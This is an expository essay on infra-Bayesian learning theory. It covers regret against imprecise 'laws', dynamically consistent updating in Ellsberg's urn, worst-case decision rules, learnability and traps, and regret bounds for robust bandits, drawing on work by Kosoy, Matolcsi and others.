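In an online discussion, one reader asked why regret should be averaged over laws by probability but computed for the worst case within each law. Kosoy replied that reinforcement learning already uses both prior-weighted and worst-case regret, and that the infra-Bayesian versions are direct analogues. Her papers concentrate on bounds that hold for every law in a class and need no prior. An agent could also have Knightian uncertainty about the laws themselves, and the resulting definition of regret includes the prior-weighted and worst-case versions as special cases. But if an agent has a prior over laws, its prior-weighted regret is exactly what it loses by not knowing which law is true, so Kosoy considers it a natural measure of how well the agent learns.

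The reader then asked where probabilities for the laws would come from, given that an agent uses laws because it cannot describe the true environment. Kosoy answered that the list of hypotheses probably contains a useful coarsening of the truth, meaning a law that allows the true environment but leaves some of its details open. One could start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but takes too much computation to use, then replace each hypothesis with a less detailed law that the agent can compute with. This gives a probability distribution over laws.

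She also described the prior as a way to demand low regret on most laws while giving less weight to complex ones, which take longer to learn. Because no regret in the sum is negative, if the weighted regret is r, the regret on a law with probability ζ is at most r/ζ. The gambler's weighted regret is $8.96 and each law has probability 1/2, so the regret on either law is at most $17.92. For a law with probability 1/100, the same weighted regret would give a bound of $896, which is useless in a game that pays at most $100.

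The second interpretation is easier to defend. Two laws can both be true of the same sequence, such as "even bits are always 0" and "odd bits are always 1", so a law's weight cannot in general be the probability that it is the only correct one. The weights make more sense as specifying how much regret the agent will tolerate under each law. There are other ways to specify this, and another participant in the discussion suggested minimizing the largest regret over a set of laws. In the gambler's case this also favours the test, whose largest regret is $9.01, compared with $30 for each of the other two policies.

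### What should the agent believe after "not yellow"?

With a single probability distribution, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule will carry out the plan it thought best at the start. The obvious extension to a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, but an agent that does this may abandon its original plan.

Ellsberg's urn is an example. It holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow. The probability of drawing black is an unknown λ, so the probability of drawing yellow is 2/3 − λ. Someone draws a ball and will announce only whether it is yellow. The agent wins $100 if it is yellow, and otherwise bets on red or black for the same prize. Planning to bet on red therefore amounts to betting on "red or yellow", and planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow". The lower expectations of those bets are $33.33 and $66.67, so the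 agent plans to bet on black.

The agent then hears that the ball is not yellow. Bayes' rule gives red a probability of

(1/3) / (1/3 + λ),

which is 1 if the urn has no black balls and 1/3 if it has 60. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectations are now $33.33 for red and $0 for black, so the agent switches to red, even though its plan was made for exactly this announcement.

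This reversal can cost the agent money. Suppose it has already bet on black and can switch to red for $10. It pays, because the bet on red is still worth $23.33 after the fee. Judged from the start, however, the policy of paying to switch has a lower expectation of $23.33, while keeping the bet on black has one of $66.67. The agent lacks what economists call dynamic consistency. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, by Hanany and Klibanoff (2009), uses the same kind of urn to explain what dynamic consistency requires of agents who dislike unknown probabilities.

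The plan worked because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, so a poor chance of winning on black came with a good chance of winning on yellow. Conditioning each distribution separately discards this connection. If yellow paid nothing, the agent would plan to bet on red from the start and would still bet on red after the announcement. The right bet after "not yellow" therefore depends on what the agent would have won on yellow.

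Infra-Bayesianism keeps a record of that amount. It replaces each distribution with a pair (m, b). The measure m assigns weights to outcomes, like a probability distribution whose weights need not add up to 1, and b is a constant called the offset. The value of a bet f under the pair is

m(f) + b, where m(f) = Σ m(ω) f(ω),

and the agent takes the minimum over all its pairs. At the start, m is an ordinary distribution and b is zero. When an observation excludes some outcomes, the agent removes their weights from m without rescaling the others. It then adds to b the reward it would have received in those outcomes, multiplied by their weights.

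After "not yellow", the pair for each λ has a weight of 1/3 on red, a weight of λ on black and an offset of $100 × (2/3 − λ). The two bets have these values:

- Red is worth $100 × (1/3 + 2/3 − λ) = $100 × (1 − λ), which has a minimum of $33.33.
- Black is worth $100 × (λ + 2/3 − λ) = $66.67 for every λ.

These are the figures from the original plan, so the agent still bets on black. If yellow pays nothing, every offset is zero, red is worth $33.33 and black is worth $0, again as planned. The method always preserves the plan because the updated value of a bet is the expectation of the whole plan with its terms regrouped. A final step shifts and rescales the values, without changing their ranking, so that a certain reward of 0 is worth 0 and a certain reward of 1 is worth 1. With one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandits,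 where their agent behaved identically to a Bayesian one.

Keeping the weights unscaled also preserves how strongly each distribution predicted the observation. An example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows that the offset is also needed. An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the first of two possible environments, it earns 1 for naming the side correctly and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, and on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. Its best policy is always to say "tails", which has an expected reward of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Always naming the side correctly has an expected reward of 1 in the first but only 0.25 in the second.

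Both environments give heads a probability of 1/2, so seeing heads is no evidence for either. An agent that ignored the tails branch would be indifferent, since each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. An agent that uses offsets also counts what its answer on tails would have contributed, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The worst-case value is then 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails" as planned. If its policy had been to say "heads" on tails, the offsets would be 0 and 0.25, and "heads" would be the better answer. The agent therefore has to know what it would have done and earned in situations that never arose, and the update rule does not make this easier to compute.

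The agent also has to update its prior over laws. It updates each law separately and multiplies the law's weight by a factor that replaces the probability of the observation. To get this factor, the agent calculates the value under that law assuming the highest possible reward after the observation, then subtracts the value assuming the lowest. Rewards on the branch that the observation excludes stay fixed. For the urn, with rewards in units of $100, the factor for "not yellow" is 1/3 if yellow pays nothing and 1 if yellow pays the full prize. If nothing the agent does matters under a law, the factor is zero and the law is eliminated.

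Updated beliefs therefore depend on the agent's rewards, whereas a Bayesian can work out what is likely without knowing those rewards. Economists who wanted dynamic consistency have accepted a similar dependence on preferences. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, selected according to the agent's preferences, the observation and the available choices. In the urn, for instance, discarding every composition with fewer than 30 black balls would give a bet on black a lower expectation of $50 and a bet on red one of $33.33. Kosoy has said that a rule equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one appeared in economics in 1993, and that the main novelty lies in combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning.

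Another solution restricts the credal set instead of the update. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) recounts Epstein and Schneider's result that separate conditioning is dynamically consistent if the set is "rectangular", meaning that it contains every combination of a possible probability for the observation with possible probabilities for what follows it. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) uses this approach to remove the inconsistency in an Ellsberg example. For the 90-ball urn, the rectangular set combines every probability of yellow from 0 to 2/3 with every probability of red after "not yellow" from 1/3 to 1. The agent then prefers red both before and after the announcement, but its probability of red now ranges from 1/9 to 1, although it knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Rectangular sets suit the casino better,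 because the rate in each round there can take any value in its range, whatever happened before.

### Is worst-case choice paranoid?

Defenders of infra-Bayesianism argue that an agent that ranks policies by lower expectation need not expect disaster everywhere, because it takes the worst case only within each law and its prior contains many laws. For example, the possibility of a stroke in the next few seconds need not stop the agent from planning for next week. One law in the prior can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this law will plan accordingly. On this account, the agent assumes the worst only about what is unknowable, meaning whatever is not constrained by any law it can learn.

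The agent need not be paralysed, but how cautious it is in practice depends on which laws its designer includes in the prior. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent a single law for two arms whose chances of paying could change at every step, within [0.3, 0.7] for the first arm and [0.4, 0.8] for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, even if the first arm keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since whatever sets the rates might be luring the agent. By their account, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the rates would also pull the second arm. If the agent's prior also included a law under which the first arm's chance never falls below 0.65, the agent could learn from a run of good results on that arm.

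In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one arm gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, but not safe ones, the 70 per cent arm also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm gave rewards more often, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was safe. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that assigned a definite probability to the world being risky. The table shows the results for those that always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

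| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution protected the infra-Bayesian agent from a badly wrong prior, but a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did equally well in the risky worlds and far better in the safe ones. The arms in a safe world differ by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose the worse arm 99 times. If it treated "safe" and "risky" as two laws with prior probabilities, it could use the better arm, but it would then be one of the Bayesian agents in the table and just as vulnerable to a wrong prior.

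The charge of paranoia is therefore partly right. Infra-Bayesian agents need not assume the worst about everything they are unsure of, but they can miss large gains when a law leaves open something that a more detailed law would have settled. Diffractor and Vanessa point out that an agent will get more reward than its guaranteed minimum if its environment is not hostile. It may still get much less than it could have. What counts as unknowable also depends on the particular agent's list of laws and its limited computing power.

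Lower expectation is one of several ways to choose with a credal set. *Conservative Updating* (2021) uses a unanimity rule from the economist Truman Bewley, under which an agent prefers one bet to another only if it has a higher expectation under every distribution in the set. Leonid Hurwicz's rule averages the lower and upper expectations with fixed weights. Hanany and Klibanoff provide consistent updates for several more rules, including minimax regret, smooth ambiguity and variational preferences. These rules can lead to different choices between a bet on red and a bet on black from the 90-ball urn when yellow pays nothing, because red has an expected value of $33.33, while black's could be anywhere from $0 to $66.67.

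| Rule | How the agent judges a bet | Red or black? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expectation | By its lowest expected value | Red |
| Hurwicz | By a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values | Black if the highest has more than half the weight |
| Minimax regret | By the most it could lose, in expectation, compared with the other bet | Tie |
| Unanimity | By whether it is better under every distribution | No preference |
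| Smooth ambiguity | By averaging over the distributions, with a penalty for spread in the expected values | Red, if black and yellow are treated alike |
| Variational preferences | By the lowest sum of its expected value and a charge for implausible distributions | Red, unless urns with few black balls carry a large charge |

Variational preferences are close to infra-Bayesianism. They add a constant (the penalty) to the expected value under each distribution, just as infra-Bayesianism adds a constant (the offset) to the value under each measure. An agent that uses infra-Bayesian updating can therefore start with a plain credal set and later rank its options much as an agent with variational preferences would.

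## Which properties does learning require?

A gambler who tests arm A only once does not learn in the strict sense, which requires the loss per round to approach zero as the game gets longer.

Suppose the reward in each round lies between 0 and 1, and a game lasts T rounds. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one policy π_T for each length T, such that for every environment e in the class

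Reg_e(π_T) / T → 0 as T → ∞.

The agent can use a different policy for a longer game, but its choice of policy cannot depend on which environment is the true one. The average regret may fall quickly in some environments and slowly in others. For a class of laws the definition is the same, with regret against the law, Reg_Λ, in place of Reg_e. (Much of the literature uses an endless game in which later rewards count for less. The agent becomes more and more patient, which has the same effect as lengthening the game.)

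### Two doors

Some very small classes are not learnable. For example, suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. In environment E, the left door leads to a reward of 1 per round forever, and the right door leads to 0 per round forever. In environment F, the doors are swapped.

Let q be the probability that the agent's policy opens the left door. In E the agent loses everything with probability 1 − q, so its average regret is 1 − q. In F its average regret is q. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, however long the game lasts. Tossing a fair coin gives an average regret of 1/2 in both environments, and always opening the same door gives an average regret of 1 in one of them. An environment is a law that assigns each policy a single distribution, so E and F also form a class of laws that is not learnable.

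The agent can identify its environment with certainty from its first reward, but by then it can no longer use the information. A trap is a mistake from which the agent can never recover, and whether a trap prevents learning depends on the whole class of environments. The class containing only E is learnable, because opening the left door has no regret there. E and F together would also be learnable if a reliable sign in front of the doors showed which environment the agent was in.

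Now suppose that the agent can walk back out of the wrong room, but the walk takes 1,000 rounds. It can try the left door and walk back if the reward is 0, losing at most about 1,000 rounds of reward. That is 10 per cent of a game of 10,000 rounds and 0.1 per cent of a game of a million. Both environments are now learnable together. When the loss from every mistake is limited, a patient agent can make enough mistakes to learn what it needs to know, provided that they take up a shrinking share of its time.

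### Which conditions rule out traps?

Kosoy considers it fairly clear that something like the absence of traps is enough for learnability, but the theorems cover more specific conditions.

The simplest condition is that nothing carries over from one round to the next, as in the casino. Any class of bandits with a finite number of arms is learnable, and so is any class of robust bandits, in which each law gives a credal set of outcomes for each arm. The proof uses a policy that needs no list of laws. The gambler pulls the arm with the best average so far and never stops testing the others, though the share of rounds spent on tests shrinks towards zero.

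Suppose the generous law is true, so that arm A pays at least 70 per cent of the time on average, whatever schedule the casino follows. After enough pulls, A's average will almost certainly be at least 0.7, minus a small margin. The gambler leaves A only if another arm has a higher average, so the rounds spent on that arm have also paid about 0.7 or more on average. If the casino raises an arm's rate to attract the gambler and then cuts it, that arm's average falls below A's and the gambler leaves. In the long run, the gambler's average reward is therefore at least 0.7, which is the most any policy can guarantee under the generous law.

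Learning is also possible when the game consists of episodes and nothing carries over between them. The agent can treat the hypotheses as the arms of a bandit, following the best policy for one hypothesis in each episode and observing how much reward it gets. This works for any finite set of such hypotheses.

A broader condition allows actions to have lasting effects. Suppose the world has finitely many hidden states, and the agent sees only some features of the current one. The environment is communicating if, for any two states, some policy is certain to get the agent from one to the other eventually. Any class of finite-state communicating environments is learnable. Kosoy has proved a corresponding result for laws, under the condition that the agent has a way back no matter what happens in the parts the law leaves open. A law that does not specify whether a door locks behind the agent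 can fail this condition even if the real door never locks.

A countable class of hypotheses is learnable if every finite subset of it is learnable. The agent orders the hypotheses and uses a policy designed for the first n, where n grows with the length of the game. Every hypothesis is eventually included, and if n grows slowly enough, the average regret on the first n hypotheses still goes to zero.

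### Why does an optimal policy learn?

A learnable class has at least one family of policies that learns it, but this does not by itself imply that a Bayesian agent's policies learn it. A theorem shows that they do if the class is countable and the agent's prior gives every member positive probability. Specifically, if π*_T maximizes the prior-weighted expected reward in a game of T rounds, then the policies π*_T learn the class.

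The proof compares the optimal policies with some family π_T known to learn the class. Let ζ_i be the prior probability of hypothesis i, and let ε be any small number.

1. Some finite number of hypotheses have all but ε/2 of the prior probability between them. Average regret is never more than 1, so the remaining hypotheses contribute at most ε/2 to the weighted average regret of π_T.
2. In a long enough game, π_T has an average regret below ε/2 on each of the finitely many hypotheses from step 1. Its total weighted average regret is therefore below ε.
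3. The optimal policy π*_T has the lowest weighted regret of all policies, so its weighted average regret is also below ε.
4. The average regret on hypothesis i is at most the weighted figure divided by ζ_i, as before. It is therefore below ε/ζ_i, which goes to zero as ε does.

The same proof works for laws. It requires only that regret is never negative, that average regret is at most 1, and that the optimal policy minimizes the weighted sum. For laws, a policy is optimal if it has the highest prior-weighted lower expectation, so the theorem applies to infra-Bayesian agents.

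Every condition in the theorem matters. If a hypothesis has prior probability zero, regret on it does not affect the weighted sum, so an optimal policy can do arbitrarily badly there. If a class is uncountable, no prior can give every member positive probability. If a class is not learnable, optimal policies still exist but may not learn. For example, an agent that gives environment E a probability of 0.6 should open the left door, and will then earn nothing if the true environment is F.

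In a game of any fixed length, the bound in step 4 is still weak for hypotheses the agent considers improbable. Optimal policies also usually require too much computation to find, so researchers prefer theorems about every policy with low regret.

### Why are good predictions not enough?

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result about how opinions merge. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that, under this result, a Bayesian agent's predictions eventually match the true environment if that environment has positive prior probability, but only for the policy the agent follows. The agent can remain wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

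In the original gambler's problem, arm B pays half the time and arm A pays either 80 or 20 per cent of the time. Suppose the gambler thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that A pays at the higher rate, and cares only about the next dollar. One pull of A then has an expected value of 0.1 × $0.80 + 0.9 × $0.20 = $0.26, compared with $0.50 for B, so the gambler always pulls B. The gambler's predictions are correct from the first round, because B does pay half the time. But if A pays 80 per cent of the time, the gambler forgoes an average of 30 cents a round and never receives any evidence of it.

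A gambler who maximizes the expected total over a long game would instead test A. Twenty pulls cost at most $6 in expectation and almost always reveal which kind of arm it is. In a game of 1,000 rounds, finding a generous arm is worth close to $300, so even a 10 per cent chance of finding one is worth close to $30. The theorem about optimal policies implies that such a gambler will test A when the game is long enough. The merging theorem does not imply this, because it applies to every policy, including those that never explore.

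### What can a learner do without?

A learner does not need an exact description of the world. If it has low regret against a true law, its expected reward is close to that law's guarantee or above it. When several laws in the class are true, this holds for each of them, so in the long run the learner does at least as well as the best of their guarantees.

For the same reason, the agent need not find out which laws are true. It doesn't need to distinguish between two laws, even incompatible ones, if the same actions are best under both. A gambler who knows that arm A pays at least 70 per cent of the time can keep pulling it without finding out whether the upper limit is 80 or 90 per cent.

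Frequencies do not have to converge either. Suppose the casino sets arm B's chance of paying at 0.4 for one round, 0.6 for two, 0.4 for four, 0.6 for eight and so on. B's average payout keeps swinging between about 0.47 and 0.53, so there is no long-run rate to learn. But the law that the chance stays between 0.4 and 0.6 is true in every round, so its guarantee of 40 cents a round still holds.

Whether a learner must be able to compute its hypotheses is more controversial, because part of the case for giving up realizability rests on the cost of running them. In the discussion under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, one reader offered a counterexample about graphs, which consist of points with lines joining some of them. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other, and an independent set is a set of points with no lines between them. An unknown function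 assigns a number to every graph, and the learner has two hypotheses about it:

- The number is the size of the graph's largest clique.
- The number is the size of its largest independent set.

Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either number for large graphs in general, and most computer scientists think none exists. Yet the learner needs only one question to find out which hypothesis is true. It draws 100 points, joins every pair, and asks for the number. The first hypothesis predicts 100 because the whole graph is a clique, while the second predicts 1 because no two points are unjoined. The reader concluded that how hard it is to learn must depend on the class as a whole, not on how hard each hypothesis is to compute.

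Kosoy accepted the example but called such cases contrived. She thinks a class is rarely feasible to learn if some of its hypotheses are infeasible to evaluate. Restoring realizability would require a class that people can specify in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. She finds it extremely implausible that any class meets all three conditions.

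The example does show that identifying a hypothesis can be much easier than running it, but not that the learner can then use what it has learned. If the agent earns its reward by stating the number for new graphs, it still cannot compute that number efficiently, even if it knows that the first hypothesis is true. The definition of learnability does not account for this difficulty because it places no limit on how much computation a policy uses.

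### True laws and useful laws

Because a law can leave outcomes open, it is easy to write a true one. For example, the law that anything can happen is true in every environment. If rewards depend on what the agent observes, this law guarantees only the lowest possible reward whatever the agent does, so every policy has zero regret against it. A class that contains only this law is therefore learnable, and every policy learns it.

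A law therefore has to be informative as well as true. Suppose that arm B's chance of paying a dollar varies between 0.45 and 0.55, and a third arm, C, always pays 42 cents. The table shows four laws that differ only in their description of B.

| Law about B's chance of paying | Is it true? | Arm with the best guarantee | Guarantee per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Yes | C | 42 cents |
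| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | Yes | C | 42 cents |
| Between 0.45 and 0.55 | Yes | B | 45 cents |
| Exactly 0.5 | No | B | 50 cents, which the casino may not pay |

A gambler whose only laws are the two broadest can pull C for ever with no regret against either, although B would pay more. If the class also contains the third law, the gambler must end up earning an average of at least 45 cents. Adding the fourth does no harm here, but the gambler cannot rely on its guarantee. The designer of a learner no longer has to include the exact truth among its hypotheses, but does have to include laws that are true and narrow enough to favour good actions. The definition of learnability does not guarantee that the class contains such laws.

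### How much does low regret guarantee?

David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied infra-Bayesianism on a research scholarship, concluded that its guarantees are better than the classical ones but still weak. He suspects that useful laws would need an infeasible amount of detail.

His main example is an agent that chooses X or Y in each round and then sees a 0 or a 1. In terms of rewards, it earns 10 whenever it sees a 0, plus 1 whenever it chooses X. Its choices don't affect what it sees, so it should always choose X. The bit is 0 at positions divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 4, 9 or 25, and 1 at all other positions, which are the square-free numbers. The sequence begins 1110111001.

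A flawed policy might choose Y for as long as the bits match the square-free pattern and switch permanently to X if they ever deviate. If the agent's hypotheses are ordinary environments with finitely many states, none of them follows the pattern indefinitely, so under each one the flaw makes almost no difference in a long game. The policy therefore learns the whole class, but it makes the wrong choice in every round in a world that does follow the pattern.

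Laws can rule out this flaw if they are detailed enough. Suppose one of the agent's laws is that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, while the rest can be anything. At least a third of the bits are then 0, so always choosing X guarantees an average of 10/3 + 1 = 4.33. This law allows the square-free pattern, in which about 39.2 per cent of the bits are 0. The flawed policy earns an average of only 3.92 on that pattern, so it has a regret of about 0.41 a round and does not learn the law.

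A slightly less detailed law does not exclude the flawed policy. If the law specifies only that every fourth bit is 0, always choosing X guarantees 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. The flawed policy earns 3.92, which is more than that, so its average regret against this law goes to zero. In general, low regret ensures that an agent will not earn much less than any true law guarantees. If the world turns out better than the guarantee, the agent can forgo the difference and still have low regret. On the square-free pattern, always choosing X would earn 4.92, which is 1.42 above the weaker guarantee and 0.59 above the stronger one. The flawed policy earns 1 less than that in every round, so only the stronger law excludes it.

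Matolcsi makes the same point with a story. An agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and its laws don't cover the rest of its life. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. These events are worth more to it than avoiding a burn, so it is now above its guarantee, and nothing in the theory prevents it from touching the stove.

Kosoy replied that the agent would touch the stove to explore, not to celebrate. She argued that a learner has to test whether an action that looks bad is sometimes good, and that chemists who mixed strange substances may once have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring the stove, and he found it odd that the agent would disregard what it had already learned because of the weather. Kosoy agreed that low regret does not rule out this behaviour. She added that a natural algorithm, which repeatedly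 picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, would touch the stove only if doing so were part of the best policy under some plausible hypothesis.

Kosoy also looked for a stronger requirement than low regret. One idea was that the agent should settle on a policy that remains optimal for the true law when a little noise is added. This fails because several laws can be true at once and have different optimal policies. In her example, observation p is worth 1 more than observation q, and action a is worth 0.1 more than action b. Under a law that allows anything to happen, the best policy is always to take a. Under a law where b causes p and a does not, it is better to take b. Both laws are true in a world where b causes p, and no policy is best for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never be certain that the stove is useless, so it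 may have to keep touching it occasionally.

Matolcsi and Kosoy also disagree about what a learner should achieve. If an agent earns rewards for predicting bits and every fourth bit is 0, learning that law guarantees that it gets at least a quarter of all bits right, but not that it predicts those 0s correctly. On the square-free sequence, for example, it could always guess 1, be right about 61 per cent of the time, and get every fourth bit wrong. Matolcsi would have preferred a guarantee about those bits. Kosoy thinks that overall success is what matters, and that a wrong guess on one bit might make others easier to predict. Her standard is reasonable for judging agents, but it leaves outsiders unable to infer from a regret bound what an agent will do in a particular situation.

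### Can laws be detailed enough?

One way to protect the agent from its own good luck is to give it laws under which the stove always burns and everything else in the agent's life is worth at least c per round on average. With many such laws for different values of c, the agent would always have one whose guarantee was close to what it was earning.

Matolcsi objects that the law has to specify the period over which the average is taken. If it requires at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations will eventually violate it. Any other law with a fixed period has the same problem. Taking the average over the agent's whole life avoids this, but then the law has to refer to the length of the game, which can make learning impossible. His example is a law under which the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns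 things to gold. Testing this law means being burned for half of any game, however long, whereas if the gold came after 10,000 burns, testing would take up a smaller share of the game as games got longer.

Kosoy finds it natural to assume that some prior is both rich enough and feasible to compute with. She argues that a simplicity prior over programs with limited running time almost qualifies, and fails only because certain computational problems are hard. Deep learning also shows that simple algorithms can do well in many domains, which suggests to her that their success has a mathematical reason. An agent could also reason about some hypotheses symbolically without running them. The success of deep learning is evidence that the world has structure which feasible learners can exploit. It is weaker evidence that a manageable list of laws can express this structure, since deep learning systems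 were not built from such laws.

The prior matters even when a class contains no traps. Matolcsi imagines an agent that receives messages in Morse code promising a long run of good observations if it keeps making an otherwise bad choice until round 1,000. The agent complies, but the good observations don't follow. It then receives an apology and the same promise for round 10,000. If the agent's prior gives high probability to honest messages of this kind, and very low probability to such messages appearing for any other reason, it will keep complying. In his calculation, it gives up only after about 18 per cent of its effective lifetime. The class can be learnable because each promise concerns a limited number of rounds, but no hypothesis in it describes a world of repeated lies. A badly chosen prior over laws can cause the same problem.

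A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this, but it might do so for Bayesians too. Solomonoff induction is an idealized predictor that considers every computable pattern and favours those with short programs. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that a version of it learns that every even-numbered bit is 0, even if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. They left open what happens when the even-numbered bits are 0 only 80 per cent of the time. Their result weakens the claim that a learner needs laws to pick up partial regularities. But Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, so the result does not show that a feasible Bayesian would do as well.

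### Learning in a world that has traps

All of the positive results above assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The real world has many traps, and death is the most obvious. Matolcsi notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when its environment may contain traps. An agent with a prior can still choose the policy with the highest weighted value, as in the example of the two doors, but how well it does then depends on whether the prior was right.

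In an online discussion of Kosoy's research, a critic doubted that the right way to deal with traps is to assume that great destruction is hard to cause, or that the world is generally favourable to learners. The critic's example was chlorofluorocarbons, industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. Avoiding that disaster took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with and nobody could have acquired alone in a lifetime. It also depended on regularities, such as the laws of physics being the same everywhere, which let people study a danger on a small scale before it happened on a large one. These regularities help a learner in the same way as the sign in front of the two doors, and a theory that used them would need assumptions about how safe observations relate to dangerous actions.

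Another researcher doubted that theorems about worlds without traps would help much in building a safe agent from a language model. Kosoy answered that she does not usually think of building agents from language models as a viable route to AI that shares human goals, and that researchers need a theory of agents before they can judge confidently which routes are promising. For her, the trap-free theorems are early steps towards that theory. Anyone relying on them for a particular agent would also have to show that the agent can survive its own exploration.

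## How fast can such hypotheses be learned, and at what computational cost?

Learnability only requires average regret to approach zero, so a learner can meet the definition even if it needs a trillion rounds or a century of computing between rounds. Researchers have sharper results for robust bandits, in which each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set over outcomes and nothing carries over from one round to the next.

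The learner in a robust bandit game knows the arms, the possible outcomes, the reward function r(x, y), the class of hypotheses and the number of rounds T. It does not know which hypothesis, h*, is true. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. An adversary, who knows the arm and everything that has happened so far, picks any distribution in the credal set h*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
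4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y).

The adversary stands for whatever the hypothesis leaves open, and it need not be hostile. The value v*(x) of an arm is the lower expectation of its reward over h*(x), and V* is the highest value of any arm. The regret is

R_T = T V* − E[r(x_1, y_1) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

### A game in a disc

Suppose each outcome is a point (y1, y2) in a disc of radius 1, and each arm is a number x from −1 to 1. The true hypothesis fixes the mean of y1 at x/2 and leaves y2 unspecified. The reward is y1 + y2/2.

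The mean outcome has to lie in the disc, so the mean of y2 can be anything from −√(1 − x²/4) to √(1 − x²/4). The lower end is the worst for the learner, which gives

v*(x) = x/2 − (1/2)√(1 − x²/4).

This is −0.933 for x = −1, −0.5 for x = 0 and 0.067 for x = 1, so x = 1 is the best arm. A learner that plays x = 0 for 1,000 rounds has a regret of 567 if the adversary always minimizes the learner's reward, and 67 if y2 averages zero. If it plays x = 1 instead and y2 averages zero, it earns 500, so its regret is −433.

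But the learner does not initially know the rule for y1. Under another hypothesis, arm x might fix the mean of y1 at −x/2, which would make x = −1 the best arm.

### Regret that grows with the square root of time

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced this game. If the number of arms is finite, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits suffice, because they earn almost as much as the best single arm in hindsight, which earns at least V* per round on average. Their regret bound grows as the square root of the product of T and the number of arms, so it is useless for games with infinitely many arms, such as the one in the disc.

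One of Kosoy's examples is a city that chooses new timings for its traffic lights every day. People in one district drive to the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown, and so is the average traffic on the third road. Every hypothesis leaves open how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema, because that depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Ordinary bandit methods fail because the same timings can have different average results on different days. Adversarial methods for infinitely many arms need the reward to depend on the timings in a regular way. That requirement can fail here, because drivers may all change their plans once a red light exceeds a certain length. Kosoy requires regularity only in the constraint on traffic, and her algorithm's regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic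 factors.

Her constraints are equations about the average outcome. Inequalities can be much harder to learn from, and Kosoy notes that simple classes in which each hypothesis only sets a limit on the expected reward often do badly. If a hypothesis sets a minimum expected reward for arm x, the adversary can give the same modest reward on nearly every arm. Pulling those arms then doesn't show which arm has a higher minimum.

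*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much wider range of problems. An arm can be a policy for a whole episode, and the outcome can be everything that happens in that episode, so the framework includes episodic reinforcement learning. Appel and Kosoy adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent must give up while it cannot tell the remaining hypotheses apart.

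Credal sets complicate the question of which hypotheses an agent can tell apart. If arm B's chance of paying always stays between 0.45 and 0.55, no amount of data will refute the hypothesis that it stays between 0.4 and 0.6. If the chance is sometimes 0.4, data can refute the narrower hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a distance that depends on direction:

D(Ψ → Φ) = the largest distance from any distribution in Ψ to its nearest distribution in Φ.

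The distance from the narrow range to the broad one is zero, but the reverse distance is not.

Their upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret to grow as a power of T smaller than 1. For robust linear bandits, the class Kosoy had studied, they reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis class from Z² to Z. For episodes of H steps in a world with S states and A actions, their bound grows as H√(S³AT), where T is the number of episodes. The previous bound grew as H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶, which is a billion episodes for 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps.

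### Which constraints can a learner handle efficiently?

None of these regret bounds for infinitely many arms came with a guarantee about computing time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a class with an efficient learner. A learner is efficient here if its computing time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem's description, and its regret grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. Without the limit on regret, a slow learner could count as efficient by postponing its hard computations until T was enormous.

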